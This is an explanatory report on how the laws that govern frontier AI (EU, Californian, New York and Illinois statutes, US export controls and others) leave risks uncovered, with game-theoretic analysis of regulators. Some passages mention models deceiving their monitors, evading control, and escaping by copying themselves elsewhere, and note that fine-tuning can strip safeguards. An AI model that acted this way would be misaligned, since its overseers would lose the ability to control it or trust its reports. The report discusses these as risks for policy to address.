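# Gaps between the safety rules that govern frontier AI

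## The rules that apply to frontier AI and what brings each into force

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models of their time, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A single model can write software, explain a chemical reaction and draft a contract. Governments worry that it could also help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or that its developer could lose control of it.

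Several bodies of law apply to frontier AI, and none covers all of it. A few recent laws address AI models directly, while older ones apply when a model is an exported technology, software on sale or part of a medical device. Each set of rules, or regime, has its own purpose and usually its own enforcer. Each also has a trigger, a fact that brings it into force, such as a shipment, a sale, a certain amount of computing power or a stated purpose. The result can be a gap, meaning a risk that concerns several regimes but that none of them requires anyone to control.

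### Models, weights and agents

A model is a very long list of numbers called weights. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers set a language model's weights with a training program that hides words in an enormous body of text, has the model predict them, and adjusts the weights until the predictions improve. One model can do many jobs because this process doesn't tie it to a particular purpose.

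Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model and change it. Some developers publish the weights for download, which makes the model open-weight, and cannot take them back. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. The provider of a hosted model can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually with far less computing than the original training. Wang and colleagues point out that someone can fine-tune a model without knowing how the first developer built it, and the first developer may not know that this is happening or why.

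An agent is a model connected to software that runs the commands the model writes. The software sends each result back to the model, which writes the next command, and this repeats until the job ends or someone stops it. An agent can use websites, send email and run code with little step-by-step direction.

Several laws sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a language model, engineers estimate it as six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ for its strictest model rules, but below the 10²⁶ threshold that California, New York and Illinois use.

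### Laws about the models themselves

The core of these laws began as frontier safety frameworks, which the leading developers wrote voluntarily. Each framework states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the state's SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of such voluntary commitments into something outsiders can monitor and enforce.

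The EU's AI Act (2024) reaches further than the American laws. It binds providers of general-purpose models, meaning those who develop a model that can competently do a wide range of tasks and place it on the EU market under their own name. Under draft guidelines summarized in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a model can be placed on the market through hosted access as well as downloads. Every provider must maintain documentation and have a copyright policy, with some relief for open-source releases. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, run adversarial tests on it, report serious incidents and secure it against intruders. These additional duties apply even to open-source models. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though providers can try to rebut this. In April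 2025, an estimated 11 providers worldwide had models above that threshold.

Those duties began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. In the intervening year, according to the Commission, the office collected information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, most of whom had signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. The office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

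California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The statute, reproduced in the AI-law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so each company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this light-touch approach on the grounds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The drawback is that if a company leaves a risk out of its framework, there may be no commitment from anyone to manage it.

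A developer's duties under SB 53 depend on its training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by that developer. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a framework. Smaller ones must still publish a short transparency report when they release a model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that skips its report breaks the law but faces no stated penalty.

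The law's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow too. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the listed things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evading control. Read literally, the cyberattack clause excludes a $2 billion attack if a hacker steers the model through it step by step. The hacker would be breaking other laws, but the developer's duties under this one would not cover the attack.

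Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It repeats California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, but differs in administration and enforcement. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. The office receives reports, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

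Illinois followed with SB 315, which became law on July 7, 2026. It uses the same thresholds, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. It adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to assess their compliance. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first such mandate in the United States and doubts that many firms yet have both the technical expertise and the independence to do the work. Registration starts on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini, Connecticut uses the two thresholds for a narrower purpose, protecting employees who report dangers, and its ban on retaliation took effect on October 1, 2026.

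President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a federal review of new frontier models. Participation is voluntary, so the order does not create duties like those the states impose.

### Laws that reach AI by another route

US export controls apply to transfers, so even a dangerous model does not trigger them merely by existing. The Export Administration Regulations, enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, require a license before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, or for certain end uses. Advanced AI chips are the familiar example. The transfer can be a shipment abroad, an electronic transmission, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a "deemed export", which is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States.

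Cybersecurity law has one branch for intruders and another for manufacturers. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. Federal prosecutors bring the cases, and some victims can sue. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds manufacturers of hardware and software on the EU market. Under the text the EU adopted in 2024, their duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting began on September 11, 2026, and their duty to build secure products begins on December 11, 2027.

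Synthesis screening applies when a biological design is made into physical DNA or RNA, regardless of what software produced the design. Companies that make DNA or RNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The US government has relied on research funding to encourage this. A 2024 framework tied screening to federal grants, and a further policy followed in 2026.

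Whether sector and product law applies mostly depends on a product's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker states. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, regulates software as a medical device when the maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The EU's AI Act also has sector rules, which cover a list of "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education and migration control. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. It has been in force since July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that the EU already regulates. For now, the EU is enforcing its rules on models but not its rules on many of the riskiest uses. The amendment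 also added new prohibited practices and widened the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports.

| Trigger | Regime | Who must comply | Who enforces | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model placed on the EU market; strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act, model rules | Model providers | European Commission's AI Office | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
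| Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | California SB 53 | Frontier developers | California Attorney General | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| The same thresholds, plus a link to New York | New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New York Attorney General, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| The same thresholds, plus a link to Illinois | Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Illinois Attorney General | Registration from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
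| Export, re-export or release of a controlled item | US export controls | Whoever makes the transfer | Bureau of Industry and Security | In force |
| Access to a computer without authorization | US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Everyone | Federal prosecutors; some victims can sue | In force |
| Sale of a digital product in the EU | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers | National authorities | Reporting since September 11, 2026; remaining duties from December 11, 2027 |
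| Order for synthetic DNA or RNA, in the US chiefly with federal research money | Synthesis screening | Grant recipients and, through them, suppliers | Funding agencies | 2024 framework; further policy in 2026 |
| Medical purpose stated by the maker | US medical device law | Manufacturers | Food and Drug Administration | In force |
| Intended use on the EU's high-risk list | EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Makers and users of the system | Mainly national authorities | Starts December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

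### How a gap opens

The rows of the table have little in common, and gaps open between them in four ways.

One gap is a mismatch between what a law regulates and what causes the harm. Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models are a poor target for regulation because their many uses share little except technical properties such as size and compute, which are easy to measure but often poor indicators of harm. A law that targets general-purpose models can also miss dangerous specialized ones. A model trained only on genomes might help to design a dangerous virus and still be too specialized to count as a "foundation model" under SB 53. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses and impacts. That works well for hiring or lending, where someone already supervises the use. It is harder to see how it would work for a weapon, because its maker would not seek approval.

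Rules that apply only above a threshold leave gaps below it. Under SB 53, a start-up with $400 million in revenue could train a model using well over 10²⁶ operations and have to publish its supported languages and intended uses, but no assessment of catastrophic risk. In the law's findings, California's legislators acknowledge that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary. Starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but its recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts.

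Discretion also creates gaps, because several bodies may have the power to act on a risk while none has the duty. If a developer tells New York's office that a model has deceived its monitors in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe, the office must review the report and consider sending it to the state's Attorney General, but it need not pass it to any federal agency that could trace the danger further. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange these confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The platform would make sharing easier, but it would not by itself create a duty to share reports or act on them.

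A model can cause harm in a state whose safety law doesn't cover its developer. For example, New York's RAISE Act probably doesn't cover a foreign company that develops a model abroad, runs it only on foreign servers and never offers it in New York, even if a local criminal uses the model to plan an attack on a hospital in Buffalo.

A gap differs from weak enforcement, where a duty exists but the enforcer lacks the staff, money or will to apply it. New York could become an example of weak enforcement. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. The Attorney General announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*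 (EconoTimes, 2026). In Europe, the think tank Pour Demain judged the EU AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a study cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* More inspectors would help in both places, but they could not make a start-up below the revenue line assess catastrophic risk, because it has no duty to do so.

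Some gaps in the law are deliberate exemptions. The RAISE Act exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities, and all three state laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. The exempted activity may still be dangerous, but changing the rule means reopening a political choice, whereas an unintended gap may need only better drafting. Gaps created by thresholds are harder to classify. California's legislators chose the $500 million figure to spare smaller companies, but acknowledged in their findings that it might not remain adequate.

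Several kinds of evidence bear on how much these gaps matter, and they support different conclusions. Theory, mostly from law and economics, explains why regulators with separate mandates can leave a risk uncovered, but it doesn't show how often they do. A close reading of statutes can establish that no duty exists, and a review of company frameworks can show whether developers have voluntarily filled the gap, but neither shows whether anyone would be harmed. Tests measure whether a danger is technically real, such as whether cheap fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, but usually under conditions that are easier to control than those in the real world. Incidents, including several in 2026, happened under real conditions, but they are few, and the public learns mainly of those that somebody noticed and disclosed. The history of medicine, finance and biotechnology covers decades and shows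 what happened to gaps once regulators found them, but products in those fields changed far more slowly than AI does.

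## Why several regulators can leave a risk to none

Legal scholars and economists have long asked why a problem that concerns several government agencies can end up with none of them in charge. They mostly explain it by what officials gain and lose by acting. An opposing school, borrowing from engineering, holds that several regulators are safer than one because each can catch what the others miss. Which school is right depends largely on whether the regulators check the same thing and whether each becomes less careful because the others are there.

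### Shared problems and missing authority

In *The Regulatory Commons* (2003), the law professor William Buzbee described how regulators who share a problem tend to neglect it, much as herders who share a pasture tend to overgraze it. An official who takes on the problem is unlikely to get the credit, and other regulators' decisions may make the new rule ineffective. Doing nothing carries little risk, because the public seldom blames any one agency for the way things already are.

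Suppose a model starts giving amateurs usable advice on growing a dangerous virus. The Commerce Department could try to restrict the model's export, the agencies that fund biology could tighten DNA screening, and California's Attorney General could check whether the developer had followed its own framework. Each step might help a little, but an official considering any one of them could reasonably think another agency was better placed to act.

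The regulators in Buzbee's commons have the power to act. Sometimes no regulator does, which the legal scholar Jacob Gersen called "underlapping" jurisdiction in a 2006 article. Gersen's *Designing Agencies* (2011) sorts statutes by whether the legislature gives a power to one agency or several, and whether that power covers a whole subject or only part of it. Jurisdictions overlap when two agencies have authority over the same matter, and underlap when neither does. A vague statute can make it hard to tell overlap from underlap, because when it is unclear whether two agencies both have authority, it is often also unclear whether either does.

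Gersen adds that Congress might leave the boundary between agencies' authority vague on purpose, so that they build expertise and compete for authority. This works only if agencies want more authority, and the evidence that they do is mixed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) insisted before the Supreme Court that it had no power over greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said for many years that it had none over tobacco. Gersen calls this "under-reaching". An agency may prefer to keep firm control of what it already has rather than fight over something controversial.

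### How authority comes to be divided

Fifteen federal agencies have a part in American food safety. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, give several reasons why Congress divides work this way. Each congressional committee wants a share for the agencies it oversees. Lawmakers who disagree can compromise by giving a task to two agencies with opposite leanings, hoping for a result in between. Lawmakers may also want the expertise of both agencies, or want to make it harder for an industry to win over its regulators.

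Other divisions arise by accident, as Congress adds powers over decades and courts later reinterpret their boundaries. Freeman and Rossi point out that this can produce a system nobody would vote for as a whole, even if majorities approved every part. The divisions in the American rules for frontier AI seem to be accidental. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, long before companies sold access to language models, and the states that recently wrote laws about models had no power to change federal export rules. Freeman and Rossi think Congress might support better coordination where a division was accidental, but expect it to resist changes to a division that serves its members' interests.

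They also avoid the common term "redundancy" for these arrangements, because it suggests that the agencies duplicate each other. Some nearly do, such as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, so one can pursue a case that the other neglects. In food safety, by contrast, the FDA sets standards for most foods while the Department of Agriculture covers meat, poultry and processed eggs, so meat inspectors do not provide a backup check if the FDA overlooks a danger in lettuce.

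Most of the rules for frontier AI resemble food safety, where agencies mostly oversee different products, more than antitrust, where agencies' authority overlaps. For example, export controls can't replace DNA screening when a buyer in Ohio orders a gene from a supplier in Iowa, because the gene never leaves the country.

A risk may go unregulated even when two agencies have authority over it. *Duplicative Delegations* (Marisam 2011) shows that federal statutes very often give two agencies what can reasonably be read as the same authority, usually by accident or as a by-product of some other aim. According to Freeman and Rossi, Marisam argues that the most common result is abdication.

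### The volunteer's dilemma

A simple game shows why two agencies with the same power might both hold back. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analyzed a group whose members all benefit if at least one makes a sacrifice. Each would rather somebody else did it, but if nobody does, they all lose. Diekmann linked the game to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had described among bystanders to an emergency.

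Suppose n regulators face the same risk, and each chooses whether to act at the same time as the others, without consulting them. Each regulator that acts loses c. If at least one acts, every regulator gains b, which is larger than c.

A regulator that acts gets b − c for certain. A regulator that holds back gets b if at least one other acts, and nothing otherwise. If each regulator holds back with probability q, the other n − 1 all hold back with probability q^(n−1), so holding back is worth b × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average.

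In what game theorists call the mixed equilibrium, each regulator chooses at random between acting and holding back. It will do this only if both options are worth the same to it. If acting costs c, the benefit is b, and each regulator holds back with probability q, the two options are equal when q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n regulators hold back is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The table shows the results when acting costs a fifth of the benefit.

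| Regulators | Chance that a given regulator holds back | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |
| Very many | Close to 100% | Close to 20% |

A lone regulator always acts, because the benefit exceeds the cost and nobody else will provide it. Each additional regulator makes it more likely that none acts. Adding regulators doesn't make the others better off either, since each one's average payoff stays at b − c, which it could have secured by acting.

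The game has other equilibria, in which one regulator acts and the rest leave the job to it. These are much better for the group, but the regulators need some way to settle who acts. *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* reports that when one member has lower costs than the others, groups coordinate on having that member act. A statute could also settle who acts by naming a lead agency.

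Somebody is also more likely to act when inaction would do more damage, as Archetti points out in *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict*. With five regulators, if the benefit rises from five times the cost of acting to twenty times, the chance that nobody acts falls from 13% to about 2.4%. By this logic, regulators should be less likely to neglect a possible catastrophe than a nuisance, provided they take the catastrophe seriously beforehand.

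The percentages are only illustrative. *Procedurally Rational Volunteers* argues that the evidence does not support one of the model's central predictions, that larger groups are less likely to produce a volunteer. It offers a different theory of how people choose that fits their behavior better. The idea that agencies are tempted to wait for somebody else is better supported than any exact estimate of the effect of adding a fifth agency.

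### How real agencies differ from the players

In the game, everyone is free to act or not, but statutes can limit either choice. If a law orders an agency to act, holding back can bring lawsuits and hostile hearings, so the agency has much less reason to wait for others. An agency with no legal authority cannot volunteer at all. The formula should therefore count only the bodies with the power to act, and for some risks there are none.

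A difficult investigation would also take up a far larger share of resources at New York's tiny AI office than at a federal department. This difference helps if everyone knows which agency can act most easily, but it does harm if the agency with the clearest authority is the least able to use it.

The benefit b needs the most care, because officials respond to the credit or blame that follows from a decision, which can be very different from the benefit to the public. An agency that acts first may get most of the credit, which makes it keener to act than the formula implies. But preventing a disaster often earns little credit, because nobody sees what was prevented. If acting would leave officials worse off, the formula no longer applies and nobody acts, regardless of how many regulators there are or how large the danger to the public is.

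Agencies can also talk to each other, and they can wait to see what the others do. An agency that notices the others doing nothing can still step in, so permanent neglect is less likely than the table suggests. Waiting is riskier with an open-weight model, because its release cannot be undone.

Finally, action by one regulator may not be enough. In the virus example, export restrictions would not stop an amateur in the model's home country.

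### The case for several regulators

The political scientist Martin Landau became interested in redundancy through an emergency landing in which the pilot used other features of the airliner to make up for a faulty rudder. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and attributed its reliability to that redundancy. On this view, a government can be more reliable than any of its agencies if their work overlaps. Redundancy is mathematically attractive because adding backups one at a time multiplies reliability, according to a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022).

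If one regulator misses 20% of dangerous cases, adding a second that is equally good and works independently cuts the share that both miss to 4%. A third like it cuts the share that all three miss to 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But when every step in a process has to work and none has a backup, each added step lowers the chance of success. Acquisition Talk calculates that such a process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

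Landau kept to this view in *The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988), which warns that drives for efficiency remove the spare capacity that protects an organization from its own mistakes. In one of its examples, Chrysler stopped keeping an inventory of parts at a new assembly line, and a strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. Merging regulators for tidiness could remove a safeguard in the same way. Freeman and Rossi, who generally prefer coordination to mergers, imagine a drilling regulator that enforces its safety standards laxly and a Coast Guard inspection that catches a violation anyway.

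If each of two regulators has a 20% chance of failing, Landau's and Diekmann's calculations both give a 4% chance that they fail together. Adding a third regulator lowers the chance that all of them fail to 0.8% in Landau's calculation but raises it to 9% in Diekmann's, because Diekmann's regulators each make less effort when there are more of them, while Landau's work just as hard. Three regulators are no better than one that misses 20% of cases once each of the three misses more than about 58%, because 0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58 is roughly 0.2.

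Which pattern prevails may depend on how close the agencies' aims are to the legislature's. Gersen summarizes a model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which a second agency improves results if the agencies' aims are far from the legislature's, but makes them worse if the aims are close, because each agency then leaves the effort to the other.

The arithmetic also depends on the checks failing independently. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) examines how far engineers can rely on that assumption. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems, and losing all three had seemed impossible. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled them all.

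The equivalent for regulators is a shared blind spot. Suppose that each of three regulators still misses 20% of dangerous cases, but 5% of cases are invisible to all of them. The share missed by all three is then about 5.4%, compared with 0.8% if their misses were independent, and with ten regulators it is still 5%.

California, New York and Illinois share a blind spot because their laws use the same thresholds. A start-up below the revenue threshold is exempt from the framework duty in all three states, and a fourth state with the same thresholds would not change that. The additional laws do provide a backup if one state's Attorney General lacks the staff or interest to enforce its law. The EU's law does more to cover the blind spot, because its strictest model duties don't depend on revenue and would apply to the same start-up if it placed its model on the EU market.

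### Readiness for failure as a public good

Companies, like regulators, might leave a problem to others. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies a similar argument to everyone who would have to respond to an AI disaster, including developers, cloud providers and the operators of critical infrastructure. Mengesha argues that they concentrate on preventing failures and prepare too little for the failures that still happen. In one example, a model escapes its developer's control by copying itself elsewhere but then fails to make itself more capable. It would be unclear how serious the emergency was, and companies and agencies might only then be learning each other's plans.

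Mengesha attributes this to readiness being a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they helped pay for it. A developer that keeps staff on standby, slows its work or limits where customers can use a model bears the cost itself, while everyone benefits, including its competitors. Committing in advance to a specific response also limits managers' freedom and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. A badly chosen warning sign either sets off false alarms, which damage its credibility, or lets harm build up unnoticed. Monitoring also needs steady funding, without which it declines into occasional checks.

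This is harder to solve than the volunteer's dilemma because one contributor is not enough, and nobody knows how much preparation is needed. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which players had to contribute together to avoid a climate catastrophe. When the players were uncertain where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it and understood the stakes. Frontier AI developers face the same uncertainty because they disagree about how much risk is too much and do not know how others would respond.

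The argument that developers will prepare too little is plausible, but Mengesha doesn't measure what they spend on readiness or estimate what they should spend. Developers also have some selfish reasons to prepare, since a serious failure could drive away customers and bring lawsuits. The argument is therefore strongest where the harm would fall mostly on outsiders who could not trace it to one company. It doesn't justify spending less on prevention, which Mengesha still ranks first for the most extreme risks.

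### Predicting gaps and confirming them

These theories suggest that gaps are likely where several bodies may act on a risk but none must, where no agency is the obvious leader, and where success would go unnoticed. Gaps are also likely where lawmakers copy a threshold from an earlier law, along with whatever it leaves out. They are less likely where one well-funded regulator has a clear duty to address a risk and the public would notice if it failed.

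A theory of regulators' incentives cannot establish that a particular gap exists. Greenhouse gases and tobacco both looked like cases of underlap, since the EPA and the FDA each denied having authority. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, so the EPA already had the power. The FDA later claimed authority over tobacco, but in 2000 the Court ruled that it had none. That gap was real, and it lasted until Congress passed a new law in 2009. The difference between the two cases depended on the wording of the statutes and the Court's reading of them, so no one could have found it by studying the agencies' incentives. A theory of incentives also could not have shown that the tobacco gap mattered, which medical researchers had established decades earlier by showing that smoking kills.

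## Model weights in export and security law

Comparing the laws can show who has a legal duty to protect a model's weights, but not whether harm results when nobody has that duty. Developers have commercial reasons to guard their models even without a legal duty, and imposing one may achieve little.

Suppose an American company with more than $500 million in revenue trains a closed model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The weights are a computer file, and different laws apply depending on what happens to it. The company may keep the file to itself, a thief may copy it, or the company may publish it. A competitor may also imitate the model without having the file, through distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers.

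### Who has to protect the weights

California's SB 53 requires covered companies to describe in their safety frameworks how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. As with the rest of the framework, each company chooses its own standard, so modest protection could be enough. A company must report stolen weights to the state as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, even if the thief is a foreign intelligence service.

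The EU is stricter. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to secure models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure, and the voluntary code of practice adds detail. Companies that sign the code must state which attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a government. They must also encrypt the weights and keep a register of every device and location that holds them. If someone steals the weights, the company has about five days to report the theft to the AI Office.

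The code's security commitments don't apply to a model less capable than one the public can already download. They also end when a provider publishes a model's weights, since the weights are no longer secret.

Organizations other than the developer may also hold a model's weights. A cloud company may store them to sell access to the model, a bank may run a copy on its own machines, and an outside laboratory may receive one for testing. SB 53 applies to developers and the AI Act to providers, so neither directly requires these other holders to protect the weights. A developer can require security by contract, and general cybersecurity law covers some holders, including large cloud companies in the EU. But if a small laboratory loses its copy, regulators have no case against it under the frontier laws.

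### The control on exporting weights

The US government came closest to covering those other holders with an export rule that it never enforced. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added entry 4E091 to the US export control list to control the weights of certain advanced closed models. The entry covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations and required a license to export their weights anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells on JD Supra.

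The rule, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended to weights produced abroad in data centers that used controlled American chips, including weights that were later fine-tuned (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). It included a warning to cloud companies that they might be aiding an illegal export if they helped certain foreign customers train such a model. Companies headquartered in listed favored countries could receive weights without a license, but only if they stored them in a facility that met specified security guidelines. That condition would have protected weights after they left the developer.

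The rule also had two exemptions, which the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described when the rule came out. It didn't cover published weights or a closed model that was less capable than the best open one, even if training the closed model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

Because of the second exemption, the scope of the control depended on what other developers published. The imaginary company's model might need a license in March but not in April, because a Chinese developer had released a better one in between. The exemption made sense if the aim was to deny foreign rivals an advantage, since they could download the better model, but it made less sense as a safety measure, since the company's model would be just as dangerous in April.

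Sources disagree about what became of the rule, partly because they describe different dates. The official documents give this sequence:

| Date | Official act | Status of 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Commerce issues the rule, with most compliance due from May 15 | In effect, but compliance not yet due |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the rule and plans to rescind it | In effect, unenforced |
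| May 12, 2026 | The Government Accountability Office reviews the announcement | Still in effect, unenforced |
| November 19, 2026 | A new interim final rule takes effect | Rescinded |

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, whether Commerce's press release was a rule. An agency must send a rule to Congress before it can take effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was a rule, because it applied to everyone the regulation covered and set out how Commerce would treat them in future. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the regulation, which would remain in place until the rescission was finished. GAO therefore found that the regulation "remains legally in effect".

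Exporters were still subject to a license requirement that the government had promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case and could change its mind. A company charged under the rule could have argued that it had relied on Commerce's announcement.

The uncertainty about the rule's status ended in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and confirms that the government never enforced it. Some parts of the 2025 framework survive, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the new rule removes 4E091. An investor newsletter, Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), says the deletions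 include the control on foreign-made weights, the warning to cloud companies and the definition of "model weights". 4E091 was therefore dormant from May 2025 until its removal on November 19, 2026. The new rule is already in force, though the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

The export regulations no longer list model weights specifically. Unlisted items that come under the regulations generally need a license only for embargoed countries, blacklisted buyers or prohibited uses such as weapons programs. Weights may not come under the regulations at all. Mayer Brown (2026) points out that the 2025 rule controlled weights without settling whether a model is "technology", which the law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use something. Commerce can still try to restrict a particular model by writing to its developer, as it did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Fable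 5 and Mythos 5. Without such a letter, the company in the example could probably sell its weights to an ordinary business in Indonesia without a license. The advanced chips needed to run them would require a license unless the buyer had an American parent company.

### After a theft

If a hacker breaks into an AI company's servers and copies its model weights, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies. The Act applies less clearly to insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to open a file don't violate the Act by opening it for a forbidden purpose. An engineer whose job includes handling the weights might therefore be able to take them without violating the Act.

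The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 covers much of what this leaves out. It makes it a crime to steal a trade secret, or knowingly receive a stolen one, if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. That requirement gives developers a reason to invest in security, since careless ones may lose the law's protection.

Enforcing either law requires finding the culprit and bringing the case to court, which is difficult if the culprit works for a foreign government. Neither law can erase a copy of the weights on a server abroad. 4E091's license requirement would have added little protection against theft, because someone stealing weights would not apply for an export license, but its storage conditions might have prevented some thefts.

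A thief can also post the file online. In 2023 someone did this with the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, and copies soon spread too widely for Meta to recall. People who download a leaked model without knowing where it came from have not stolen anything. In practice, the model's weights are then as available as those of a model the developer chose to publish.

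### Publishing the weights

US export regulations exclude published information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that this covers information that is publicly available without restrictions on sharing it further, including on public websites. The exclusion is older than 4E091 and has outlasted it.

This can look absurd, because under 4E091 the company would have needed a license to send its weights to one customer in Vietnam but not to give them to everyone in the world. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the exemption for leaving most open-source AI outside the export controls that the government built to slow China's progress.

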